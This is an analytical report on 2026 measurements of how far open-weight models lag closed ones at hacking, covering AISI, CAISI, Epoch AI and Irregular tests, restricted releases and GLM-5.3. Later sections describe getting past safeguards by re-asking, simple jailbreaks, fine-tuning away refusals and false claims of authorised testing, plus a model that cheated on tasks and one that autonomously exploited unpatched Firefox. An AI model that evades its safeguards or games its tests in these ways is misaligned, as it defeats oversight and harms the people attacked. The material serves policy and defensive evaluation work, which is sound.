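Tom Uren objected that open-weight models make denial "an unwinnable battle". In June, he pointed to an independent evaluation in which Kimi 2.5 was competitive with Opus 4.5 on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws. He thought the low-skilled hacker in Addis Ababa could by now have automated his attacks just as well with Qwen 3.6, which the hacker could run himself. Uren wanted governments to stop relying on export bans and strong safeguards and prepare for a time when everyone has a model as good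 as Mythos 5 on their desk. ICLE's *You can't export control the future* likewise argues that protecting systems will matter more than denying adversaries the means to build models.

Uren found support in a joint warning issued on 22 June by the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes (2026), an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The agencies expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They urged company leaders to install fixes faster, disconnect systems that don't need to be online, replace unsupported software, limit who can reach critical systems and rehearse for a breach. They also wanted defenders to use AI.

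The Five Eyes agencies didn't mention open-weight models in their warning or say whether restricting access was worthwhile. Uren went further than the text in taking it to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep powerful hacking models from attackers. The agencies also gave no figures or examples to support their timeline. Two American agencies signed the warning while the Commerce Department was still keeping Mythos 5 from every defender in the five countries.

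This table shows when each group could first use the hacking capabilities of a Mythos model, and therefore whom the restrictions delayed. It covers the period from the announcement on 7 April to Fable 5's return on 1 July.

| Group | First access | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 Glasswing partners | 7 April | None |
| Private chat group | 7 April, reportedly | None |
| About 150 further partners | 2 June at the earliest | At least 8 weeks |
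| Buyers of Fable 5 | None, unless they got past its safeguards | More than 12 weeks |
| Criminals and hostile states | No confirmed access | More than 12 weeks, if none had secret access |

The restricted release delayed attackers' access only to capabilities that Mythos had and other models lacked. Someone who wanted to break into badly protected companies could already use Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.5. On Epoch AI's index, Mythos Preview was about four months of progress ahead of GPT-5.5, though the real lead could have been much smaller or larger. The delay was most likely to hinder attackers who needed new exploits for well-maintained software and couldn't write them quickly themselves.

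Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws within the twelve weeks, so the argument for patching first holds for companies like Mozilla. That was too little time for open-source maintainers to deal with thousands of reports, or for the slower preparations Toner had in mind. The Five Eyes agencies appealed to company leaders almost 11 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so any company that waited for the appeal before acting had lost most of the twelve weeks.

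The June withdrawal is much harder to defend as a way of buying time. It kept Fable 5 off the market for 19 days because of a jailbreak, but other models could reproduce the jailbreak's results, including Kimi K2.7, which anyone could download by late June. Uren's argument is strongest here. The order led to a better classifier but also interrupted defenders' use of Mythos 5. Those who already had Mythos Preview should have been able to keep using it.

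Uren's argument is weaker against Project Glasswing, which Anthropic never expected to keep attackers out permanently. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months (December 2026 to June 2027) and might release them without adequate safeguards. AISI's general estimate of the open-weight lag is four to seven months. Counted from 7 April, that would put an open-weight equivalent earlier, between August and November 2026, or somewhat later if Mythos Preview's unusually large lead made it harder to match.

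## How far open-weight models trail on cyber tasks, measured in 2026

AISI tested two open-weight models and found that they trailed by four to seven months. Forecasts of an open-weight equal of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026 assume that this lag will hold. Other groups tested other models, or tested the same ones in other ways, and most of their estimates also fell between four and seven months. The groups measured different skills and didn't all count from the same date, so their results agree less closely than they appear to.

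### How scores and dates become a lag

The usual method is to match scores and compare release dates. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes the rule out. If the open-weight model came out on date $D$ with score $S$, and $T$ is the earliest date on which any closed model had a score of at least $S$, then

$$\text{lag} = D - T.$$

Zhipu (Z.ai outside China) released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. It scored 51 on a general index of AI ability, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But Anthropic's Fable 5 had already scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't show how long open-weight models will take to reach that score.

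The lag also grows between releases of better open-weight models. On one of AISI's tests, V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was then five months old. By 15 June Opus 4.5 was nearly seven months old. If V4-Pro was still the best open-weight model for such work, that was the lag, and it dropped to about four months the next day, when GLM-5.2 came out. Testers usually examine new models, so the lags they publish tend to be measured when the lag is shortest.

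Commey warns against treating such a lag as the time an attacker needs to find a substitute, or as the time until attacks begin. For example, attackers could try to bypass the safeguards on Opus 4.6 months before GLM-5.2 came out.

### AISI's two tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

AISI chose GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out. The first test had 70 tasks, each on a particular skill, such as attacking a website, breaking weak encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI graded the tasks by the experience a person would typically need. Eighteen suited technical people who knew little about security, 25 needed one to three years in the field, 19 needed three to ten, and eight needed more than ten.

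Each model had five attempts at each task, or 350 in all, and could process up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2 succeeded about as often as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty. According to Epoch AI, both closed models came out on 5 February, which makes the lag 131 days, or 4.3 months.

The second test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network that Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete. The network has about 20 machines in four separate sections, and a model must complete each of the 32 steps before going on to the next. AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which had come out on 24 November 2025. That makes the lag 204 days, or 6.7 months.

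GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had trouble sustaining a long plan. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, saw a similar pattern in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The model did better on short, bounded tasks than on multi-stage attacks or open-ended searches for flaws.

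Small differences in skill have a larger effect over a long chain of steps. Suppose one model has a 95% chance of getting through each step and another has a 90% chance. The first will finish all 32 steps about 19% of the time and the second about 3%. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can retry them, but the example shows how two models could perform almost equally well on single tasks and very differently on a whole intrusion.

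V4-Pro did much worse on the range than on the narrow tasks. It didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best closed models for hacking even when it was new.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |
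| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None; worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI's headline estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag therefore leaves out V4-Pro's result on the range. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has only a few of them. That is statistically sensible, but a defender worried about whole intrusions has more reason to care about the longer lags on the ranges.

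### What the runs cost

AISI also compared prices, using the rates that each model's developer advertised.

| Work | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million tokens on a range | Opus 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
| 100 million tokens on a range | Opus 4.5: about $85 | V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One narrow task | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One narrow task | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4-Pro: $0.28 |

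The figures for narrow tasks cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, so they describe work that was already easy for both. On the range, models made different amounts of progress with the same number of tokens. An attacker could run V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run. The extra runs would help if V4-Pro sometimes failed through bad luck, but not if it always got stuck at the same step.

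AISI didn't run the open-weight models on their developers' own services, so its real costs may have differed. Low prices matter most to attackers without a supply of stolen keys.

### The American assessment of GLM-5.2

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports results on two main cyber tests.

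ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each one, the model gets a vulnerable version and the fix, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns partial credit for intermediate steps, such as crashing the program. The other test uses difficult capture-the-flag challenges from an Arizona State University training site.

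| Score (%) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Capture-the-flag challenges | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

CAISI combined these scores with results from older tests, using a method that psychologists developed for school examinations. It gives each model $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$, and assumes that the chance of success is

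$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}.$$

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Models don't all have to take the same tests, because a success on a hard task raises a model's estimated ability more than a success on an easy one. CAISI converts ability to points, and 400 more points means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves half the tasks at some level of difficulty, a model 400 points better should solve about 91% of them.

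In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. This agrees with AISI's result on narrow tasks. Because the two institutes used different tasks and different ways of combining them, the four-month figure is fairly reliable for bounded problems. CAISI's method assumes that hacking ability is a single quantity, but its table casts some doubt on that, since GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on the challenges and lost badly on exploits.

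### Kimi K3, tested by both institutes

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. The two institutes tested it together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on both tests, scoring 32% against 24% on ExploitBench and completing an average of 17 steps of The Last Ones against 11. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

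The institutes didn't convert these results into months, and the lag depends on which result is used. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps in AISI's spring test. If the conditions were comparable, Kimi K3 was a little over five months behind on that measure. But Kimi K3 also finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs, which no model had done before Mythos Preview. By that measure, the lag was just over three months, from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of Kimi K3.

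The most serious outcome on ExploitBench is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the target run any code. The best American models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities, while Kimi K3 did not achieve it for any.

Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The best closed models succeeded in six or seven out of ten. If Kimi K3's true rate is 10%, an attacker who uses it once against each of ten similar networks has a 65% chance of succeeding against at least one. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in.

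### Time horizons and the Lyptus estimate

Like AISI, Lyptus Research, a non-profit AI safety group in Australia, measured the lag by the length of the tasks that models can do, but it required a 50% success rate instead of 80%. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025), which describes the group's early work, explains that the researchers estimated this length, called the model's time horizon, by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures.

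The first version of Peters's study, from June 2025, used five existing task sets and gave models only one attempt at each task. The 2026 study used 291 tasks and involved ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 3.2 hours, and GPT-5.3-Codex had one of 3.1 hours. Among models released since 2024, the best time horizon doubled every 5.7 months.

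Zhipu's GLM-5, which came out in February 2026, trailed the closed models by 5.7 months, as the Lyptus researchers write in a passage that Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes. That the lag equals the doubling time seems to be a coincidence, but it makes the result easy to interpret. If the best closed models have a horizon of $H_c$, an open-weight model has one of $H_o$, and the frontier doubles every $d$ months, then the lag is

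$$L = d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{H_c}{H_o}\right).$$

A lag of one doubling time means the open-weight model could handle tasks about half as long as those closed models could handle, on trend, at that date. The estimate is based on one open-weight model, and Zhipu had released three newer versions of GLM-5 by October.

### Epoch AI's estimate for GLM-5.3, and general ability

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry (16 October), ranks Zhipu's GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on Epoch AI's index of cyber tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 160. GPT-5.4 had scored 157, GPT-5.5 162 and Mythos Preview 165, so GLM-5.3 was about level with the best closed models of March and April. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

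They describe the lag as six to seven months "ago", which suggests they counted back from October. GLM-5.3 came out before then, since CAISI had published an assessment of it by 17 September. Of the closed models they list, Mythos Preview was the first to score above 160, on 7 April. Under yaroslavvb's rule, which counts from release to release, GLM-5.3 therefore lagged by at most 5.4 months. Both counts are legitimate, but the longer one measures how old the best freely available skills were in October, while the shorter one measures how quickly Zhipu reached them.

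Epoch AI found a smaller lag in general ability, measured across many subjects. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared the leading open-weight and closed models since January 2026 and found an average lag of four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's general index. Tech Jack Solutions gives the 90% confidence interval as 7 to 11 points.

These measurements don't establish that open-weight models are particularly weak at hacking, though their developers may care more about ordinary programming, where they compete for customers. An average over several months isn't directly comparable with a single reading in October, and recounting from release dates removes much of the difference. CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 also suggest the opposite, since its cyber lag was only four months, while in overall ability it matched GPT-5.2, which was six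 months old.

The measured lag also depends on which groups of models are compared. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. This gap is easy to confuse with the one between open-weight and closed models, because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's narrow tasks and nearly seven months behind on The Last Ones, although the testers and the closed models used for comparison were the same. Developers may also train on the answers to public tests, deliberately or not. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2's programming skill between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would mean a lag of two months at most. But the model did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on a new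 CAISI programming test that couldn't have been in its training data.

Token budgets can matter even more. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3-Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus let it use ten million tokens instead of two million. On the Lyptus trend, a rise that large normally takes ten months, which is longer than any lag in the table of AISI's results. If a bigger budget helps closed and open-weight models by different amounts, the measured lag will depend heavily on the token limit. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens on its full set of 96 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro still matched the same closed models. AISI hasn't published a similar check for the ranges.

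Testers also have to find the set-up that brings out a model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. AISI made no special effort to do this for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. In CAISI's maths tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Zhipu recommends. An attacker who works with one model for months may get more out of it than a tester who has a few weeks.

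The agent framework also affects results. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test by the company Graphistry in which GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges, as many as some closed models. Claude Opus solved 35 when it ran in Graphistry's own framework. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites research in which an automated search for a better framework greatly improved an open-weight model's results. Attackers can make such improvements after a model's release, shortening the lag without a new model.

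A model's score can vary even on the same test. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's assessment and 24% in the joint test a few weeks later. That difference of 2.6 percentage points is a third of Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2.

Both institutes tested closed American models with their outer safeguards switched off to see how capable they were, but ordinary customers get versions with filters that block some cyber work. For an attacker who can't get past those filters, an open-weight model that refuses little could be a good substitute sooner than the published lag implies.

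On the other hand, closed developers may have stronger models that they haven't published, a caveat from Epoch AI reported by Tech Jack Solutions. In that case, open-weight models are further behind than outsiders can measure. Companies also have models for some time before releasing them. But a measure of how long defenders have to prepare should start when they get the model or at least learn what it can do, because a hospital benefits little from months when only the developer knew about it.

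### Why a jump is harder to predict

GLM-5.2 matched closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than the earlier trend. AISI said its result doesn't predict whether future open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

The forecast that open-weight models will match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026 assumes that they follow the path of closed models after a fixed delay, including any jumps. If they instead keep improving at the old pace, they would take longer. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, so open-weight models would need to make up those seven months as well as the usual lag, and would match it between March and June 2027. Epoch AI's range for the lead was three to 13 months, which widens this forecast to between November 2026 and December 2027.

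Other developers could match a jump in capability quickly or slowly. Once they see that something is possible, they know what to aim for, and they can train on a stronger model's outputs if they have access to it. GPT-5.5 was on sale but Mythos Preview wasn't, so rivals had much less chance to copy Mythos Preview. A jump that came from a much larger training run would also be expensive to repeat, while a clever method could spread quickly. Nobody outside the companies knows how much each contributed.

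By October, GLM-5.3 had closed more of the gap than the slower forecast implied. It was two points behind GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's cyber index and five behind Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) went further in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, writing that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They meant that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits by itself, which is a lower bar than building them equally well. GLM-5.3 met that bar less than six months after Mythos Preview, but still trailed it on the index after six months.

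### Whether the gap is narrowing

Clark (2026) introduced AISI's study in *Import AI 465* by saying that the gap was shrinking, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported the same. AISI's measurements support this. It found lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, compared with four and five months on the narrow tasks in 2026.

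That comparison depends on two models in 2026 and on earlier tests that AISI ran internally and describes only in outline. AISI gives no separate 2025 figure for The Last Ones, so it's unclear whether the lag on long attacks has narrowed. GLM-5.2's 6.7-month lag and V4-Pro's longer one would both fit within the old range. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

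A shorter lag also doesn't necessarily mean that open-weight models have come closer to closed ones in ability. When frontier models improve faster, the same difference in ability amounts to a shorter lag. AISI first estimated that time horizons double every eight months. At that rate, a lag of six to ten months means that closed models could handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open-weight models could. At the revised estimate of 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. On those figures, the difference in ability stayed about the same or grew a little.

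This calculation is rough, and another reading is possible. AISI fitted the 4.7-month figure to the whole period since late 2024, so the faster rate may already have applied in 2025. In that case, the ratio fell from 2.4–4.4 to 1.8–2.8, and open-weight models did narrow the gap.

The April jump makes open-weight models look further behind. GLM-5.2's lag of four months was correct in June, but by then the closed frontier had moved far beyond Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview scored more than two and a half times as much on ExploitBench. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's cyber index with 171, 11 points above GLM-5.3, which is a larger gap than the eight points between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview.

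The evidence supports the claim that open-weight models took less time to match closed ones on short tasks in the first half of 2026 than in 2025, but not a forecast that the lag will keep shrinking to nothing. For defenders, the lag in months matters more than the ratio. An organisation that needs six months to replace its outdated software had a fair chance of finishing in time under the lags of 2025, but has a much poorer chance under a four-month lag, even if the whole change came from closed models improving faster.

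## GLM-5.3 and what users can change in an open model, August to October 2026

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, 59 days after GLM-5.2 became public. The company claimed that the new model was about as good as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 at finding software flaws, but well behind it at exploiting them. Zhipu held back the weights for about two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Those safeguards mattered much less once people had the weights and could alter them.

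### The two-week delay

Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Zhipu planned to release the model in stages, starting with selected partners. The company had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, and it would also screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only verified users would get the most sensitive security functions, through a "trusted access" programme. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights.

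The plan resembled Project Glasswing, except that the restrictions would last only weeks. After that, anyone with the hardware could run the full model without joining a programme. Zhipu acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the published weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, but subscribers to its programming service could use the model from the day of the announcement, and the cheapest plan cost $18 a month. During the delay, Zhipu also published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anthropic later found that Flash could put together a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque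 Claude* (2026), an automated news summary. If so, Flash may already have given attackers some of the capability Zhipu was holding back.

A later Reuters report on AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), confirms that the launch was in August after a two-week delay. People could therefore download the full weights from about 28 August. Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, later showed 410,074 downloads in a month. Users had also published 37 compressed versions, which need less memory, and three fine-tuned ones. The number of users is unknown because one company may download the same files many times.

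Two weeks was little time for most defenders. Six weeks after Project Glasswing began, open-source maintainers had fixed only a small fraction of the serious flaws Anthropic had found in their projects.

### What Zhipu's scores measure

Zhipu reported results on three public tests. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks built around known flaws, in which the model must examine the code and confirm a flaw by triggering an error. ExploitBench, which CAISI had used on GLM-5.2, measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known Chrome vulnerabilities into exploits. ExploitGym counts how many of 869 attack-development tasks a model completes within a time limit.

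| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, two hours | 29 tasks | 36 tasks | 105 tasks | 181 tasks |
| ExploitGym, six hours | 39 tasks | 70 tasks | 130 tasks | 247 tasks |

On CyberGym, matching scores and comparing dates would suggest that GLM-5.3 had no lag behind closed models, because it beat every one in Zhipu's table. On ExploitBench, its score of 54.4% falls between CAISI's July scores for GPT-5.5 (40.7%) and Mythos Preview (57.2%). Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 4.2 months before Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 and 4.7 months before the GLM-5.3 weights came out. Both gaps are close to CAISI's own estimate of about four months, but shorter than Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven.

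The impression that GLM-5.3 had caught up came mainly from CyberGym, which no longer separates the leading models well. Mythos 5 beat GLM-5.2 by only 6.6 percentage points on CyberGym, but by 53.6 points on ExploitBench. A high CyberGym score also doesn't show that a model can find many new flaws. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that when the test's creators looked for unknown flaws, 759 crashes yielded only nine confirmed zero-days.

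ExploitGym's time limits favour fast models. Zhipu assumed that GLM-5.3 wrote 115 tokens per second and Kimi K3 only 40, so Kimi K3 could write about as much in six hours as GLM-5.3 could in two. GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours. Kimi K3 completed 36 in that time and 70 in six hours, so GLM-5.3's lead is much smaller when both models can write about the same amount.

Developers also have reasons to concentrate on public tests. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Nathan Lambert thinks Zhipu probably cares slightly more about them than OpenAI or Anthropic does, because good scores raise its share price and help it attract capital. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of general ability, found that public tests understated the gap between open-weight and closed models, which was almost twice as large on private tests.

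Zhipu's ExploitBench figures seem sound. Zhipu's score for Kimi K3 agrees with the 32% that CAISI measured, and both CAISI and Japan's AI Safety Institute later got scores for GLM-5.3 close to or above Zhipu's. In Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 developed working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and had an interest in warning about models released without strong safeguards, but its results are consistent with the others.

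GLM-5.3 did less well on long attacks. The testing company Irregular gave it 13 scenarios based on real incidents, each requiring several dependent steps, and the model completed three of them at least once. No open-weight model had done better in Irregular's tests, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar assessment. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Open-weight models may therefore lag closed ones by about eight months on long attacks, though Irregular didn't publish an estimate of the lag.

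Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 had memorised open-source code. In a separate test, researchers planted flaws in such code and asked the model to find them. Recalled code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined, because the model could compare the altered version with the original. This comparison wouldn't reveal a flaw that was already in the original. Closed models also draw on memorised code, so it may inflate all models' scores without changing the lag much.

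### How post-training produced the gain

Zhipu built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and greatly extended the post-training, mainly through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts a task in a simulated workspace, a grader scores the result, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Nobody has to write out the solution, provided the grader can detect success. The method suits programming and hacking because a computer can often check whether the code works.

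Zhipu needed more workspaces than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build many of them. Other agents checked that the tasks were solvable and graded the attempts. Zhipu used a grader only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. Zhipu also split the records of long tasks into shorter segments so that the model could learn from work that took many steps. It tried to prevent the model from earning rewards by cheating.

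Zhipu described the new hacking skill as "emergent", although the model's training included security tasks. The DeepLearning.AI article suggests that Zhipu deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws but didn't expect its ability to exploit them to grow so much. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* cites independent evidence that the model also became much better at ordinary programming. A developer that wants a better programming agent may therefore get a better attacker too, particularly if it wants the agent to find and fix flaws.

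GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score more than doubled in two months without a new base model. Forecasts based on the average pace of earlier open-weight releases would not have predicted this jump. The result also raises the question of whether others could improve a published model in the same way.

### Removing refusals and adding skill

A model's weights hold both its skills and its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The developer creates that tendency by training the model on examples of refusals. Anyone with the weights can train it further on examples of the model complying. This takes far less work than building the model did, because the model already has the skills and only its response to certain requests has to change.

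The change is also permanent, because the developer can't update a downloaded copy. One person can remove the refusals and give the altered model to thousands of others. Le Fil IA reports that versions of GLM-5.3 without its restrictions were circulating online by the end of September.

Many attackers wouldn't need to alter the weights to get around a model's safeguards. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task in AISI's tests, asking again was enough to make it comply. CAISI called GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security mixed. The official release of GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks, although Zhipu had trained it to reject malicious ones. In Fasano and colleagues' simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

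Fasano and colleagues report that the same techniques never worked on the Claude models they tested with safeguards. This shows that GLM-5.3 required much less effort, but not that nobody could get past Claude's safeguards. Real attackers had often fooled older Claude models with false stories about authorised tests.

Removing refusals makes a model's existing skill easier to use, but doesn't help it solve problems that were previously too hard. The benefit is greatest for low-skilled criminals, who can't easily get round a refusal, and for people running agents unattended. Suppose a model refuses 2% of the requests in an attack with 32 steps, and the refusals are independent. The chance of at least one refusal is

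$$1-0.98^{32}\approx 48\%.$$

An experienced attacker could rephrase the request, but an automated attack might stop until someone noticed.

Adding skill is harder. In August 2025, around the release of its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tested a worst case by training the model to be as dangerous as it could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace and colleagues, reports that the hacking version, trained on capture-the-flag challenges, still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's threshold for high cyber risk.

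GLM-5.3 shows that post-training can achieve much more when a large developer starts from a stronger model. Zhipu had expert staff, many simulated workspaces and the computing power to use them. A small criminal group has none of these, though a state might. Consistent with this, most people who published altered versions of GLM-5.3 had made it smaller rather than trained it further. However, a state that had improved the model's hacking skills would have little reason to publish the result.

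### Better software around the same model

Users can also get better results from a model without training it. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which is separate from Britain's AISI, accidentally showed this when it first ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3. The model averaged 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) explains that on 32 of the 41 tasks GLM-5.3 never called the tool that would have graded its work.

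The institute changed three settings that controlled whether its framework kept the model's earlier reasoning, sent that reasoning back with each new request, and explicitly turned on the reasoning mode. With the same weights, GLM-5.3's average then rose to 8.34 points, while GLM-5.2's rose only to 3.37. The institute didn't work out how much each setting had contributed.

| ExploitBench results for GLM-5.3 | Score | Method |
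|---|---|---|
| Japan's institute, first settings | 3.8% | One attempt per task |
| Japan's institute, revised settings | 52.1% | One attempt per task |
| Zhipu | 54.4% | Combined results of three rounds |
| CAISI | About 61% | Best of three attempts per task |

Most of the Japanese improvement came from correcting an unsuitable set-up, so it isn't evidence that better software usually makes a model 14 times as good. But a tester who had stopped after the first run would have reported that GLM-5.3 was worse than its predecessor. Attackers can keep changing the settings until the model works. The institute therefore warned that a low score under one set of conditions doesn't show that an open-weight model lacks an ability.

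With the revised settings, GLM-5.3 also beat Claude Opus 4.8, which averaged 5.22 points. GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution for seven of the 41 vulnerabilities. In July, Kimi K3 had achieved it for none, and the best American models had averaged 20.

Better frameworks narrow the gap only if they help open-weight models more than closed ones. That can happen when an attacker spends months adapting a framework to one model, while testers and ordinary customers use standard settings. An automated search for a better framework had already improved another open-weight model's results. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding flaws, claimed in June that its agents had beaten Mythos on several tests. AISLE had a commercial interest in making that claim. The claim was also about finding flaws, and frameworks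 may help more with that than with exploits.

Open-weight models can also benefit from frameworks built by developers of closed models. Zhipu ran GLM-5.3 in Anthropic's Claude Code for all three of its cyber tests. Banning someone from Claude doesn't stop them from using the same kind of framework with another model.

ExploitBench tests the part of Chrome that runs code from websites, without the protections that normally surround it. A model that succeeds there may still be unable to break into a whole browser, so Epoch AI tried GLM-5.3 on complete browsers.

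### Attacking Firefox before its fixes arrived

Firefox's source code is public, and Mozilla's security fixes often appear in it before users receive them in a new version. Mozilla describes these fixes as ordinary improvements, but a skilled reader can work out which flaw a fix corrects and attack people who still have the old version. The time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' computers is called the patch gap.

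In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 a copy of Firefox, some simple tools and the information that was public on the day that version came out. They told it to look for fixes that users hadn't yet received. It worked offline, without further help, for up to 48 hours. To succeed, it had to build a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking anything.

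GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions tested. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) lists them as 156.0, 156.0.1, 157.0, 157.0.1, 158.0 and 158.0.1, which covers every version current between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. The same method could have stolen saved passwords or the files that keep people logged in to websites.

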